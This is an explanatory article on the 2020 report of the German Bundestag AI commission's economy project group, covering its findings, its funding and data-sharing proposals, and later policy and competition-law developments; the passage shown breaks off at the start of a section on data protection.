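# The Bundestag's AI commission on the economy: the 2020 report of the project group "KI und Wirtschaft"

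## What was the project group, and what did it find about AI in German companies?

The Enquete Commission on Artificial Intelligence was a temporary study commission of the Bundestag, the German federal parliament, and worked from 2018 to 2020. An Enquete commission brings members of the Bundestag together with outside experts to study a subject and recommend action, but it cannot make law. This one had to examine artificial intelligence (AI) and its consequences for society, the economy and the environment, and work out joint recommendations for lawmakers. One of its six project groups, "KI und Wirtschaft" (AI and the economy), dealt with companies. The group's report is chapter C.II of the commission's final report, Bundestag paper 19/23700 of 28 October 2020.

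### The commission and its economy group

The Bundestag set up the commission on 26 June 2018 according to its English summary of the final report (Bundestag, 2020), or on 28 June according to other official texts. The commission had nineteen members of parliament and nineteen experts. Schröder and Röspel (2020), who both belonged to it, count 94 meetings of the commission and its groups. They put the final report at about 800 pages, with 71 dissenting opinions (Sondervoten), in which some members reject or qualify what the majority adopted, and 6 replies to them.

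Lothar Schröder was an expert member from the trade union ver.di, and René Röspel was a member of parliament for the social democratic SPD. They reprinted passages of the report word for word, with page numbers, for trade-union readers, so their selection favours passages about work and employees.

The final report has a general part (Mantelbericht) on matters common to all groups, such as data, law and ethics, followed by a chapter from each group on its own subject, namely the economy, the state, health, work (with education and research), mobility, and media. The members declined to define AI, a term many of them found awkward and emotionally charged. Instead, they described AI systems as hardware or software, designed by people, that takes in and analyses data to solve complex problems. In practice they meant systems that learn. In 2020 they thought AI close to human ability was very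 unlikely to arrive in the short or medium term, and they kept to "weak" AI that companies and authorities already used or could realistically expect to use within a few years.

Ronja Kemmer of the conservative CDU/CSU chaired the economy group. The Bundestag's interim summary of the group's results lists sixteen people, ten members of parliament and six experts. The CDU/CSU had five seats and the SPD, its coalition partner at the time, had three. The right-wing AfD had two. The liberal FDP, the Left and the Greens each had one full member and one deputy. The governing parties therefore held eight of the thirteen full seats. The interim summary presents the majority's position as that of "the group", and members kept their dissenting opinions for the final report.

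The group met and wrote its report between February and September 2019. The interim summary is dated 18 December 2019. A few months later, because of the pandemic, the commission had to meet by video conference and could not make a planned trip to Russia and Finland. It also added a chapter on AI and the coronavirus to the general report. The Bundestag's *Übergabe von Berichten* (2020) shows Daniela Kolbe (SPD), the commission's chair, handing the finished work to the president of the Bundestag on 28 October 2020.

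The economy group changed little after December 2019, at least in the summary that opens its chapter, which repeats whole paragraphs from that month. In one of them, the group still says it would like to gather ideas for flagship projects through the commission's public consultation, although the commission had already opened its online platform for citizens in spring 2020. Most of the analysis therefore dates from before the pandemic, and from three years before ChatGPT made chatbots widely popular in late 2022.

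### The stocktake

The chapter begins with a review of the current situation and a set of common goals for 2030. It then presents scenarios for start-ups, small and medium-sized companies (SMEs, in German the Mittelstand) and large corporations. The group then analysed the strengths and weaknesses of these companies and of selected sectors (industry, commerce, finance and insurance, agriculture), and based its recommendations on this analysis.

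The group started with facts and goals because its members had begun far apart. Some focused on what AI could add to productivity and sustainability, while others feared that it would deepen the harm they already saw digitalisation doing to social justice and the labour market. They even disagreed on whether an AI system is an "empty shell", neutral in its values. Both sides had studies to cite, but the Bundestag concedes in the interim summary that nobody had generally accepted data with reliable forecasts of productivity growth, or data that separated the effects of AI from those of digitalisation in general. The group did its own stocktake without such data and asked for it in its recommendations.

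The project group praised Germany's outstanding basic research in AI, the national strategy that the federal government had adopted in November 2018, and the companies of every size that were investing their own money in the technology. But it found that AI had not yet spread widely through the economy.

The group found that German researchers and companies struggled to turn scientific results into products, and that promising pilots did not grow quickly into large projects or large firms. Digital infrastructure was late in reaching the whole country. Germany also lacked technological sovereignty, meaning the ability to develop or choose key technology without depending on a few foreign suppliers. The group saw this weakness in computing power (including hardware and quantum computing), cloud services and the pooling of data. The majority also considered obstacles to processing personal data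 a weakness, but the SPD and the Greens did not share this view.

The German strategy covered more kinds of measures than those of many other countries, and its planned spending exceeded that of France or Britain. But the 3 billion euros planned up to 2025 looked modest compared with Chinese plans. The group cited a comparison by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a foundation close to the CDU, which listed planned AI funding of 12.8 billion euros for a single Chinese city and up to 16 billion for the company Alibaba. These figures were announcements, and a city's announced fund is not equivalent to a national budget line, so the comparison gives an order of magnitude at best. The group thought that awareness among suppliers and users mattered as much as funding.

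In Schröder and Röspel's extracts, the project group expected new business models mostly where AI meets the sharing economy, or where companies can tailor products and services to individual customers. It thought a company that cannot explain an AI system's results may have good reason not to use it, or to use it only to support a human. For such cases, the group recommended more research on explainable AI and checking whether older, more transparent methods would suffice. The members saw no problem with factory halls run entirely by robots, but considered halls where people and machines move around together more difficult.

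A larger survey from the same period supports part of this picture. Rammer, Bertschek and colleagues (2020), in *Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz in der Deutschen Wirtschaft*, a report for the economics ministry, found that 60 percent of the companies using AI in 2019 relied on systems that others had developed, and only 16 percent had developed their own. AI was essential to the business of about 2,100 companies in the whole population they studied. Of 22,500 vacancies for AI work, 43 percent stayed empty. Use varied widely by sector:

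- information and communications technology: 17.8 percent of companies
- financial services: 12.2 percent
- electrical and mechanical engineering: 6.8 percent
- vehicle manufacturing: 5.1 percent
- wholesale: 1.0 percent

The survey excluded retail and agriculture, so it omits one of the group's sectors and covers only part of another. Rammer and colleagues also did not compare Germany with other countries, so the claim that weak transfer is a specifically German problem rests on the group's own judgement.

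The best-known figures in the stocktake are that only 5 percent of companies said they used AI themselves and 75 percent said it was not relevant to them (final report, p. 125). The group credits both figures to a study by the economics ministry, most likely its yearly survey of digitalisation. *DIGITAL Economy Monitoring Report 2018 Compact* (Weber, Bertschek and colleagues, 2018) gives the same 5 percent, from a survey of senior decision-makers in 1,061 businesses. A further 2 percent planned to use AI soon. The survey defined AI as computer systems or programs "capable of acting independently and of self-improvement", with machine learning as an example.

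Two details of that survey call for some caution. More companies reported using blockchain (8 percent) than AI, which raises a doubt about how well managers understood either term. And although 75 percent of companies called AI irrelevant, the long version, ZEW's *Monitoring-Report Wirtschaft DIGITAL 2018* (2018), reports that 30 percent planned to use it within ten years. If both shares refer to all the companies surveyed, at least one in twenty called AI irrelevant but still planned to adopt it, so some respondents evidently took "not relevant" to mean "not yet relevant".

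### The goals for 2030

The group set goals to strive for, labeled "angestrebte" in the headings, and members with opposing views of AI agreed on them. It wrote them in the past tense, as a look back from 2030, so they are easy to mistake for predictions.

In this picture, "KI made in Germany" has become an international mark of quality. German companies of every size sell AI products at home and abroad, and the country no longer relies solely on foreign suppliers for its applications and infrastructure. Computer science and data science are established school subjects. Germans are proud of two successful "moonshots", the group's word for very ambitious projects with a clear social benefit. Candidates the members suggested were smooth simultaneous translation, and a longer and healthier life through targeted diagnosis and therapy.

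The chapter also sets social goals. In the future it describes, AI has replaced tasks rather than people. Employees commute less, work shorter hours and have more time for care, clubs and culture, and they have a say in how their companies design and introduce AI. Energy consumption has fallen, and so has inequality as measured by the Gini coefficient. Every company in the DAX and MDAX, the main German share indices, has declared that it complies with a code of AI ethics modelled on the existing corporate governance code.

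Few of these goals could be strictly tested in 2030. One could count the declarations of the DAX companies, but the group gave only a direction and no number for the Gini coefficient. Since taxes, wages and pensions also affect the coefficient, a fall would not show that AI had contributed. The mark of quality is a matter of reputation. In the home market, 93 percent of companies say they prefer AI from Germany, according to Bitkom (2026), the association of the German digital industry, but this is weak evidence of what they buy.

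### How many companies use AI, then and now

Surveys since 2022 have produced far higher figures than the group's 5 percent.

| Survey | Period | Companies asked | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weber and colleagues | 2018 | 1,061 in industry and services | 5 percent |
| Rammer and colleagues | 2019 | manufacturing and mainly business services, at least 5 employees | 5.8 percent |
| KfW, the state development bank | 2022 to 2024 | SMEs only | 20 percent |
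| Scheufen and colleagues | 2025 | small and large companies in several sectors | 37 percent |
| Bitkom | 2025 | about 600, at least 20 employees | 36 percent |

The 37 percent figure comes from *Ziele, Nutzen-Kosten-Verhältnis und Hemmnisse Künstlicher Intelligenz in der deutschen Wirtschaft* (Scheufen, Engels and Schmitz, 2025), a study by the employer-funded German Economic Institute.

The figures of 5 percent and 36 or 37 percent don't reliably show a sevenfold rise, because surveys from around 2018 and 2019 differ by a factor of up to five. Bitkom's figure for 2019 was 2 percent. Rammer and colleagues defined AI very generally, as computers solving problems independently, and found that 5.8 percent of some 300,000 companies used it. iwd, the German Economic Institute's news service, reported soon after the ministry's survey that about 10 percent of industrial firms and related service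 providers used AI. Results can differ several-fold depending on who answers the question and what the interviewer means by AI.

A series from a single organisation is a better guide. Bitkom (2025) puts the share of companies using AI at 3 percent in 2018, 6 percent in 2020, 9 percent in 2022, 20 percent in 2024 and 36 percent in 2025. The share that neither used nor considered AI fell from 87 percent in 2018 to 17 percent in 2025. This fall is perhaps more relevant to the group's 75 percent than the rise in use, because it concerns whether managers think about AI at all.

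In Bitkom's figures, the share of companies using AI doubled between 2018 and 2020. The Bundestag's *Zusammenfassung der vorläufigen Ergebnisse* (2020), from the project group on work, gives the same values as Bitkom for 2020, with 6 percent of companies using AI and 22 percent testing or planning it. Comparing that 6 percent with the economy group's 5 percent could wrongly suggest that AI use had barely grown in two years.

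Both the number of companies using AI and the kinds of AI they use have changed. Rammer and colleagues found that 55 percent of the companies using AI in 2019 used machine learning or automated proof and nearly half used image or sound recognition, but fewer than a third used systems that understand speech or text. These companies used AI mainly in products and services and to automate processes. By 2025, according to Bitkom, the dominant use was customer contact, which largely involves language. Read literally, the ministry's 2018 definition might even exclude an ordinary office chatbot, since its underlying model usually does not improve itself while a company uses it.

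The share of companies using AI also does not measure how much they use it. A manufacturer with its own system for inspecting parts and an office that drafts letters with a free chatbot each count once. In 2025 most companies with AI used it only in individual departments, and many relied on free tools. AI use was more common among large companies (66 percent) than small ones (36 percent). Most of the increase Bitkom measured came after 2022, when chatbots and similar tools had become cheap and easy to try, and survey figures alone cannot separate that effect from any effect of German policy.

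## How did the group want the state to support AI in companies?

The majority of the economy group wanted the federal government to spend much more on AI and to target the money better. The Bundestag's interim summary of December 2019 lists start-ups, applied research, transfer into SMEs, and computing infrastructure as the main recipients. The members hoped that public money would also encourage SMEs to invest more of their own. A minority objected that only AI serving the common good deserved funding.

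It is mostly clear which of the three obstacles each measure was meant to address, although the group did not match them one by one. Growth finance, public contracts and regulatory sandboxes were meant to address the problem of pilots never becoming large projects. Cloud platforms built on open European standards were meant to reduce the dependence on foreign suppliers, and the full commission added that public authorities could help through their purchasing. Slow digital infrastructure received the least attention. The group's urgent recommendations include no specific measure for broadband, and in the Bundestag's summary of the final report, the commission only urges the federal government and the states to cooperate more closely on closing the gaps.

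### Start-ups and public contracts

Large data companies and start-ups were driving AI in other countries, so the group considered better conditions for German start-ups especially important. It recommended funds of funds (Dachfonds) to provide venture capital. A fund of funds collects money from the state and from large investors such as insurers, and buys shares in several venture capital funds, whose managers choose the start-ups. The state does not have to choose companies itself, and insurers can spread their risk without having to judge young companies. But investors pay two layers of fees, and the state has little say over which companies get the money.

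The commission wanted the EU, the federal government and the states to offer funding above all in the growth phase, when a start-up has a working product but needs much more money to expand. The public development bank KfW later helped launch a fund for this purpose, the Wachstumsfonds Deutschland, which invests in other funds and had raised one billion euros when it closed to new investors in 2023. It covers many technologies, not just AI.

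The group wanted to make it easier for researchers to found spin-offs, companies that sell what they have developed at a university or institute, through simpler procedures and special rules for cooperation with start-ups. According to figures the federal government gave parliament in November 2020, the share of AI companies among new spin-offs rose between 2018 and 2019 from 17 to 44 percent at the Max Planck Society and from 22 to 35 percent at the Helmholtz Association. But the Max Planck share had been 100 percent in 2009 and zero in 2010, which suggests very few spin-offs, and the count includes companies that merely use AI. The KI Bundesverband (2023), the association of German AI companies, still judged the commercial use of research in Germany to be low compared with other countries. It also called start-ups, which it represents, one of the most important ways to bring research into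 commercial use.

The group also wanted more regional and thematic clusters, in which start-ups, research institutes and potential customers from one field work close to each other. Start-ups need customers as much as capital, so the commission wanted public authorities to give more contracts to German start-ups, with less paperwork and faster decisions. It named two procedures from EU procurement law as models.

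An authority can use a *competitive dialogue* when it knows its problem but cannot specify the solution. It publishes its needs and selects suitable applicants, normally at least three. It then discusses every aspect of the contract with each applicant separately, and may drop weaker proposals along the way. It may not share one bidder's confidential ideas with another without the first bidder's consent. Once it has found at least one workable solution, it closes the dialogue, asks the remaining bidders for final offers and chooses the offer with the best ratio of price to quality.

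An *innovation partnership* is for products that nobody sells yet. The authority negotiates with applicants, chooses one or more partners and pays them to develop the product in phases, each with its own targets. After each phase it can end the partnership or drop a partner. If the finished product meets the agreed performance and stays within the agreed cost, the authority can buy it without a second tender.

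An innovation partnership suits a start-up because it provides money during development and possibly a first large customer at the end. But both procedures run through several rounds and require officials who can judge AI proposals, so they fit poorly with the wish for quick decisions. Both had also been available since at least the EU's 2014 procurement directive, so the commission was in effect asking authorities to use them more. EU law forbids discrimination between bidders from different member states, so an authority can make a tender easier for small young companies but generally cannot reserve it for German ones.

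### Help for SMEs

For SMEs, the group mostly recommended expanding existing support. The economics ministry was already funding "Mittelstand 4.0" competence centres, regional centres where smaller companies could get advice on digital technology free of commercial interests. AI trainers work from these centres and help companies find uses for AI in their own business. The group wanted to expand the centres, the trainers' work and technology scouting, which is the systematic search for a method or supplier that fits a company's problem. Few small firms have the staff to do this themselves. The group also wanted training for employees and data cooperatives for companies with too little data of their own.

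According to the German government, more than 50 AI trainers were working at 16 centres by November 2020. Germany has over three million SMEs, so there was roughly one trainer for every 60,000 companies. Most of those companies are tiny and many would never have asked for a trainer, but the trainers could still visit only a small fraction of SMEs in person. The commission also proposed bringing scattered AI resources together on one platform under neutral, non-commercial management. This would have cost less per company, but a platform mainly helps those who already know what they are looking for.

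SME innovation remained a concern, and the government's expert commission on research and innovation made it the first of three core topics in its 2026 annual report (Bundestag, 2026). Another core topic was the development and use of AI.

### From research to practice

The group called regulatory sandboxes its central measure for putting research into practice faster. In a sandbox, researchers test a new technology under real conditions, with lighter rules than apply elsewhere. The group's examples of possible sites were a particular hospital, a training firm and a motorway. Researchers could check in a controlled way whether theoretical results hold up, and others could learn from what worked.

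The commission recognised that lawmakers would have to create the legal framework, because an authority cannot suspend a law. In the hospital example, Germany could relax some of its own rules for the sandbox, but it could not waive the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is EU law. Patients also do not choose a hospital in order to take part in an experiment. Both problems are smaller on a closed stretch of motorway.

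The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires every member state to set up, or take part in, at least one AI sandbox. These sandboxes differ from what the group had in mind. The law still applies inside them, but the authorities advise developers and do not fine those who follow the advice in good faith. The idea was also circulating widely by 2019, so the Act is not evidence that the group influenced EU law.

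One of the group's smaller proposals was a Germany-wide standard contract for universities and companies that develop something together. These partners have to settle who owns the results, who may patent them and how to divide the income. Each negotiation takes time, and a start-up may have no lawyer to handle it. A template would give both sides a starting point, although they would still have to agree on what an invention is worth. The group also wanted a funding programme to link basic research more closely with practical use.

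The commission recommended moonshot projects for cases of market failure, where a field is not yet ready for the market or competition does not reward a socially useful application. According to the passages of the general report that Schröder and Röspel reprint, public money can support a technology until it pays for itself, as it often has in the past. Of the two moonshots the group suggested, targeted diagnosis and therapy fits this reasoning better than simultaneous translation, because companies including Google and DeepL of Cologne now offer live speech translation commercially.

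The government was already trying something similar on a smaller scale. In 2019 the research ministry started three pilot competitions for ambitious innovations, one of them for an energy-efficient AI system. The ministry received 27 outlines for the AI competition and funded eleven consortia until the end of 2020. The three competitions were also meant to provide lessons for SprinD, a new federal agency for breakthrough innovation.

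### Trust and a market for German AI

The group thought Germans were still ambivalent about AI and that this could hold back both sales and use of the technology. It recommended an information campaign to explain AI, show good examples and ease worries. But the members agreed that public concerns would fade only if harmful developments were also effectively prevented.

Buyers would also need a way to recognise trustworthy products. The KI Bundesverband had developed an AI quality seal in 2019, which the group considered suitable if it gained a broader base of support and more concrete criteria. These are large conditions, because an association of AI companies has a conflict of interest when it issues a seal for AI companies, and customers cannot know what the seal certifies without concrete criteria.

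The group also suggested an international classification of AI products and services, similar to the energy label on a refrigerator. The energy label works because a laboratory can measure a refrigerator's electricity use in a standard test, and the result will be roughly right in any kitchen. An AI system has no comparable single measure, because its error rate depends on the data and the task. A system that sorts invoices well may be useless or dangerous for sorting job applications. A label could still report separate properties, such as energy use or whether an outside body has tested the system, but the group did not specify any.

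The group was similarly cautious about its proposed brand "Sustainable AI". It saw great potential in the brand, provided that concrete requirements could be defined and enforced. The full commission explained the term as AI applications optimised for energy and resource use and for the savings they make possible. It recommended better data on both, because little was available. The general report took its figure for the footprint of training a very large neural network, more than 300 tonnes of CO2, from a technology magazine. Applications that save energy are even harder to assess, because this requires estimating what would have happened without them.

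### Monitoring under a central body

The group wanted the government to set qualitative and quantitative indicators of progress for every goal and measure in its AI strategy, and to connect these indicators with the comparisons run by the OECD, the EU and the G20. A central steering body with the power to give instructions would use the results.

This was among the most practical proposals in the chapter, and others made it too. The government's expert commission on research had asked for measurable indicators in 2019, immediately after the strategy appeared, and the think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung had developed its own set. When members of the FDP asked in autumn 2020 why the strategy still had no performance indicators, the government replied that it was compiling indicators and would keep developing them. It had not decided whether to set benchmarks for the extra two billion euros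 it had just promised for AI.

The request for a steering body was more difficult because, under the German constitution, each minister runs their own ministry independently within the chancellor's guidelines. A body that could instruct several ministries would reduce that independence. The research, economics and labour ministries shared the lead on the AI strategy, and each ministry monitored its own spending. In parliament in May 2021, even the CDU/CSU, the largest governing party, warned against fragmenting the work.

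### Was Germany planning to spend too little?

The group compared Germany's 3 billion euros with larger sums announced by Alibaba and a Chinese city ("Tijan" in the footnote, presumably Tianjin), but this comparison has further weaknesses. Only the German sum has an end date, so the other two can't be converted into yearly spending. The German sum also covers only federal money, not spending by the states or companies. Alibaba is investing in its own business, so its German counterpart would be the research budget of a company like SAP or Bosch.

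Private investment figures are fairer to compare because they measure the same thing in each country. The Bundesregierung (2024) printed 2022 figures from Stanford University's AI Index, which members of parliament had cited in a question. The last column shows investment per person, based on approximate populations.

| Country | Private AI investment in 2022, billion dollars | Dollars per person |
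|---|---|---|
| United States | 47.3 | about 140 |
| China | 13.4 | about 10 |
| United Kingdom | 4.3 | about 65 |
| Israel | 3.2 | about 330 |
| South Korea | 3.1 | about 60 |
| Germany | 2.3 | about 27 |

The group's worry was justified, but China was a poor example. Per person, private investors put nearly three times as much into AI in Germany as in China, but only a fifth as much as in the United States. The comparison with Britain supports the group's emphasis on growth finance better than its own Chinese figures do. The group had noted with approval that Germany planned more public spending on AI than Britain did, yet British companies attracted almost twice as much private money. These investment figures cover only one year, before the investment boom that followed ChatGPT.

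### What the government took up

In spring 2020 the Greens asked the government what it would do with the interim recommendations of the economy group and two others, point by point, including who would be responsible and how much money was available. They noted that, as far as they knew, no government had taken up the recommendations of an earlier Enquete commission on the internet. The government (Bundesregierung) declined to comment in its answer, *Umsetzung der Handlungsempfehlungen aus der ersten Halbzeit der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020), paper 19/18616 of 14 April. It said it did not act on provisional reports or assess them in public because that would pre-empt the final report, the debate in parliament and its own update of the AI strategy. It did promise that the recommendations of all relevant bodies would feed into that update.

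The cabinet had hoped to finish the update in the first half of 2020 but adopted it on 2 December, five weeks after the commission handed over its final report. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Bildung, Forschung und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2021), a committee report on a session of 5 May 2021, records what the government later said about the update. Federal investment in AI up to 2025 rose from 3 to 5 billion euros. The money was to fund new supercomputers, access to previously closed data pools, and permanent AI research centres linked to regional companies through "application hubs". The economics ministry planned two such hubs attached to the SME competence centres.

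Much of this resembles what the group had asked for, and the government told the committee that it had taken the commission's recommendations into account, but it did not name any measure that came from them. It had also drawn on seven expert forums of its own. The largest change, the additional 2 billion euros, came from a pandemic recovery package that the governing parties agreed on 3 June 2020. The final report did not exist yet, although the group's interim call for more money had been public for half a year. The commission may have helped build support for spending, but the documents do not show that it caused any particular item.

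The same session dealt with a motion by the FDP. Its first signatory, Mario Brandenburg, had been a deputy member of the economy group and had copied several of the group's recommendations into the motion nearly word for word, including the hospital, the training firm and the motorway. Every other party voted against it, including the CDU/CSU and the SPD, whose members had supplied most of the group's majority. This is weak evidence that they had changed their minds, since governing parties in the Bundestag routinely reject opposition motions. The FDP counted 23 sentences in the strategy that began with "We want". It praised the larger budget but complained that the ministries were slow to spend it and gave no figures on how many companies used the new advice services.

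### Technological sovereignty since then

Later assessments suggest that the dependence on foreign technology did not shrink. The government's expert commission on research compared publications and patents and found that China and the United States dominate AI development while Germany and the EU fall behind. It also found that neither Germany nor the EU leads in large language models. One of its members, Carolin Häussler, warned in a release carried by the science news service idw that Germany risked losing technological sovereignty. Publications and patents are an imperfect guide because companies keep much of what they know about large models secret, but the commission's finding about language models does not depend on that data.

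Germany had the most to build on in computing power. A Bundestag committee paper from the following electoral term describes the Gauss Centre for Supercomputing, an alliance of three national computing centres, as by far the most powerful infrastructure of its kind in Europe for science and business. It argues for extending the centre to suit AI, so that start-ups and open-source developers could train large models.

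Industry was still asking for much the same things as the group five years later. Bitkom's *Deutschland zum KI-Hotspot machen* (2025) makes ten recommendations, including more money for the national strategy, more accessible computing power, better conditions for growing start-ups, and public institutions that drive demand for AI. The repetition suggests that companies did not regard these problems as solved, though it does not prove that nothing had happened, since a trade association will always ask for more support. *Impuls zur Stärkung digitaler Souveränität in Deutschland und Europa* (Köhler-Geib, Plattner and Sinemus, 2026) again called digital sovereignty a central condition for competitiveness. It counts the ability of the state, companies and society to develop and use key technologies and critical infrastructure themselves as part of that sovereignty.

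*KI, Wettbewerb & Wettbewerbsfähigkeit* (2026), by the Kommission Wettbewerb & Künstliche Intelligenz, a new expert body at the economics ministry, contains principles and recommendations on AI and competitiveness. The commission adopted them as a whole, though not every member necessarily agrees with each one. An undated set of recommendations on the website of T-Systems, Deutsche Telekom's IT subsidiary, is more specific about hardware than the group, which had only listed it among Germany's weaknesses. The recommendations call for a strategy for diversifying and replacing chips to avoid permanent dependence on individual manufacturers. They also call for SMEs, start-ups, research institutes and universities to have easy access to AI infrastructure on suitable terms. In 2019 the group had asked for infrastructure and for help to smaller companies, but had said less about how those companies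 would get access to the infrastructure.

The group thought of AI funding as a budget that could be compared with China's and tracked with indicators. The T-Systems recommendations would instead have every ministry consider AI in all of its spending, without making AI a separate item. That may bring AI into more areas of government, but it would make a total like the 3 or 5 billion euros much harder to calculate, and so make the monitoring the group had in mind much harder too.

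## What did the group propose on data sharing and competition?

The group wanted companies to share more data with each other and lawmakers to change competition law to reduce the legal risk of doing so. It considered better access to data decisive for AI in Germany and Europe. Most of the analysis behind this view is in the general report, and the group's own chapter mainly adds remedies.

### Why data gives large companies an advantage

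The Enquete commission explained in its general report (pp. 48 and 49) that people give a learning system its initial setup, but the system learns its task from data. A company with few examples can therefore train only a limited system. According to a passage on pages 71 and 72 of the general report, which Schröder and Röspel reprint, companies with large data collections have more to train on, which strengthens their market position. Competitors with little data find this position hard or even impossible to challenge because they have no access to those collections. They could agree to pool their data, but such plans often fail because they might break competition law.

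In its chapter, the group asked for changes to competition law (p. 121) and wanted the state to favour AI applications that limit new monopolies in the digital economy (p. 126). In the Bundestag's English summary, the Enquete commission presents data cooperatives and trust centres as a way to curb the advantage of Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft ("GAFAM").

This last step is the weakest. SMEs have data that Google lacks, such as the vibration data of German milling machines, but pooling it cannot replace Google's search queries. Data pools can help SMEs build good industrial AI, but they would leave the platforms' position in search or online retail largely unchanged.

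Competition law is also probably not the main reason companies share so little data. *KI, Wettbewerb & Wettbewerbsfähigkeit* (2026), by the Kommission Wettbewerb & Künstliche Intelligenz, collects several surveys on the subject. In a 2025 Bitkom survey, 54 percent of companies neither offered nor acquired data on data markets. Elsewhere, 61 percent thought the risks of transferring data outweighed the benefits, and 74 percent said they collected all the relevant data themselves. Clearer competition law would not change much for a company that sees no use for other companies' data.

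### How companies could share data

The group wanted incentives for voluntary data sharing, to open up "data silos" that only one company or department can use. In the Bundestag's interim summary, it named no specific incentive, such as a payment or tax break. But it did want the state to keep funding large networking initiatives and to help set up new data platforms for individual sectors.

It also recommended data pools, for example in the form of data cooperatives. The members of a cooperative own it together, contribute their data and decide jointly who may use the pool and on what terms, so no outside company can take control of the data. But the members have to meet regularly to run the cooperative, and if they are competitors, competition authorities watch such meetings closely.

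Companies can avoid some of this contact by using a data trustee, a neutral intermediary that manages access to other organisations' data under agreed rules, so that they don't have to show their data to each other. In the summary that opens its chapter, the group wrote only that it had discussed trustees, but the full commission recommended "trust structures" for sharing non-personal data. The Bundestag's English summary traces this recommendation to a later section of the group's chapter, so the opening summary probably understates the group's support.

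In a data space, data can stay with its owners, and each owner decides who may use it and under what conditions. A catalogue helps others find the available data by describing it. Software called a connector gives access and enforces the owner's conditions. This works only if everyone's connectors follow the same technical standards. The group wanted the state to keep supporting International Data Spaces, an initiative that develops such standards. Several institutes of Fraunhofer, the German applied research organisation, had been working on the underlying architecture for some years, according to Fraunhofer's *Positionspapier Ökosysteme für Daten und Künstliche Intelligenz*.

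GAIA-X was a newer and broader project of the economics ministry. Its stated goal was a competitive, secure and trustworthy data infrastructure for Europe, including cloud services. The ministry presented it in October 2019, just after the group finished its main work, and the group wrote in December that it could not yet reach a final view. The full commission later mentioned GAIA-X in connection with reducing dependence on providers outside the EU, but its summary does not assess the project either.

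The group also only discussed its most coercive idea, a duty to hand over data. It would have applied to companies that win public contracts for essential services (Daseinsvorsorge) or have privileged access to data. For instance, a city could award a bus contract on condition that the operator publishes its data on delays. The operator would know about the duty before bidding, which makes it easier to justify than a demand made later. But bidders might charge more, and the city couldn't introduce the rule until the next contract.

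### An example: five machine builders

In an invented example, five competing machine builders each have records of 40 failures and want to train a system to detect faults early. If one failure in twenty comes from a cracked bearing, each company has about two examples, which is too few for the system to learn from. Together the companies have 200 failures, about ten of them from cracked bearings.

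The pool also makes it easier to test the detector. A company working alone might set aside 10 failures for testing. If the detector catches 8 of them, its measured success rate is 80 percent, with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10), or about 13 percentage points. With 50 test failures from the pool, the standard error falls to about 6 points. But if the five companies build very different machines, the pool's 200 failures may be little more useful than one company's 40.

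A trustee would hold the sensor readings from before each failure, the type of fault, and a code in place of each company's name. It would keep the key to these codes separately, train the detector and give it to every company. The companies should not see each other's customers, prices, production volumes or plans. The trustee should also hide how often each competitor's machines fail, because failure rates would reveal the machines' quality and perhaps how heavily customers use them.

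Even so, the five companies could not be certain that their arrangement was legal. EU and German law forbid agreements that restrict competition, and exchanging sensitive information can be enough to break this rule. Sharing purely technical data is usually less risky than sharing prices, but it has no general exemption. The authorities could also object if the companies dominated their market and refused to admit a sixth, or if sharing one detector stopped them competing to build better ones. The companies have to judge the legality themselves, and they can be fined up to 10 percent of their annual turnover if they get it wrong.

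### What the group wanted to change in competition law

The group proposed giving companies and people more practical control over their own data, setting clear rules of conduct for dominant platforms, and giving companies that cooperate in the digital economy more legal certainty. It also saw an urgent need to settle, at EU level, the new legal questions that data exchange and data pools raise.

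For details, the group pointed to the Commission on Competition Law 4.0, an expert body set up by the economics ministry. In its report, that commission had proposed an EU regulation that would forbid dominant online platforms to favour their own services and require them to let users take their data elsewhere. It also wanted a voluntary procedure for companies to ask the authorities about new forms of cooperation before starting them. The commission published its report in September 2019, the month the group finished its main work, which may explain why the group referred to these proposals instead of developing its own.

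Lawmakers have since adopted rules on all these points. The table shows the stage each law had reached when the Enquete commission submitted its final report.

| Proposal | Later law | Stage on 28 October 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for dominant platforms | Section 19a of the German competition act (2021) | the cabinet had adopted the bill in September |
| Rules for dominant platforms | EU Digital Markets Act (2022) | public consultation finished, proposal followed in December |
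| Legal certainty for cooperation | Section 32c(4) of the German competition act (2021) | part of the same German bill |
| Rights of access to data | Section 20(1a) of the German competition act (2021) | part of the same German bill |
| Control over one's own data | EU Data Act (2023) | announced in February |
| Data trustees | EU Data Governance Act (2022) | announced in February, proposal followed in November |

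The group's proposals match these laws well, but the timing makes it unlikely that its chapter led to any of them. The ministry that drafted the German reform had commissioned the 2019 report on competition law, so a common source could easily explain the similarities. Members of the group may have argued for the reform in parliament, where they also had a vote, but they would have had reason to do so without the Enquete commission.

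### What the new laws changed

Of these laws, section 32c(4) would help the five machine builders most directly. Companies that want to work with competitors can now demand a decision from the Bundeskartellamt, the German competition authority, if they have a substantial legal and economic interest in getting one. The authority should decide within six months. If it sees no reason to act, the companies can go ahead with much less risk, although its decision does not bind the European Commission or the civil courts.

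Under Section 20(1a), refusing to provide data that another company needs for its own business, in return for a reasonable fee, can now count as unfair obstruction. The Kommission Wettbewerb & Künstliche Intelligenz's academic team sees an unresolved conflict here, because companies that know more about each other may innovate faster but also compete less. The team says the exchange of data between competitors is still a legal grey area, where details such as internal barriers to information can decide a case. However, it sees the authorities trying to give more weight to the benefits of sharing data for AI.

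The Data Governance Act covers commercial services that connect data holders with data users, explicitly including the services of data cooperatives. These intermediaries must register with an authority, keep this business in a separate legal entity and not use the data for their own purposes. They are close to the neutral trustee that the group discussed.

The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives users of connected products a right to the data these products generate and lets them pass it on to others. The act complicates the example above. If the machines stand in customers' factories and send data to their manufacturer, the manufacturer may use even non-personal data only under a contract with the customer. The five companies would therefore need contracts that allow them to pool the data. In 2020 the group wrote about companies' control over "their own" data, but it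 is often unclear to whom a connected machine's data belongs.

Germany's 2026 law implementing the Data Act makes the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which also regulates telecommunications and energy networks, the main enforcement authority. Companies that share machine data may therefore have to deal with this agency, the competition authority and one or more data protection authorities.

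### Data protection

The group wanted to wait for the European Commission's review of the GDPR and for feedback from business and consumer associations before deciding whether the regulation needed reform. It named two possible measures to help companies comply.

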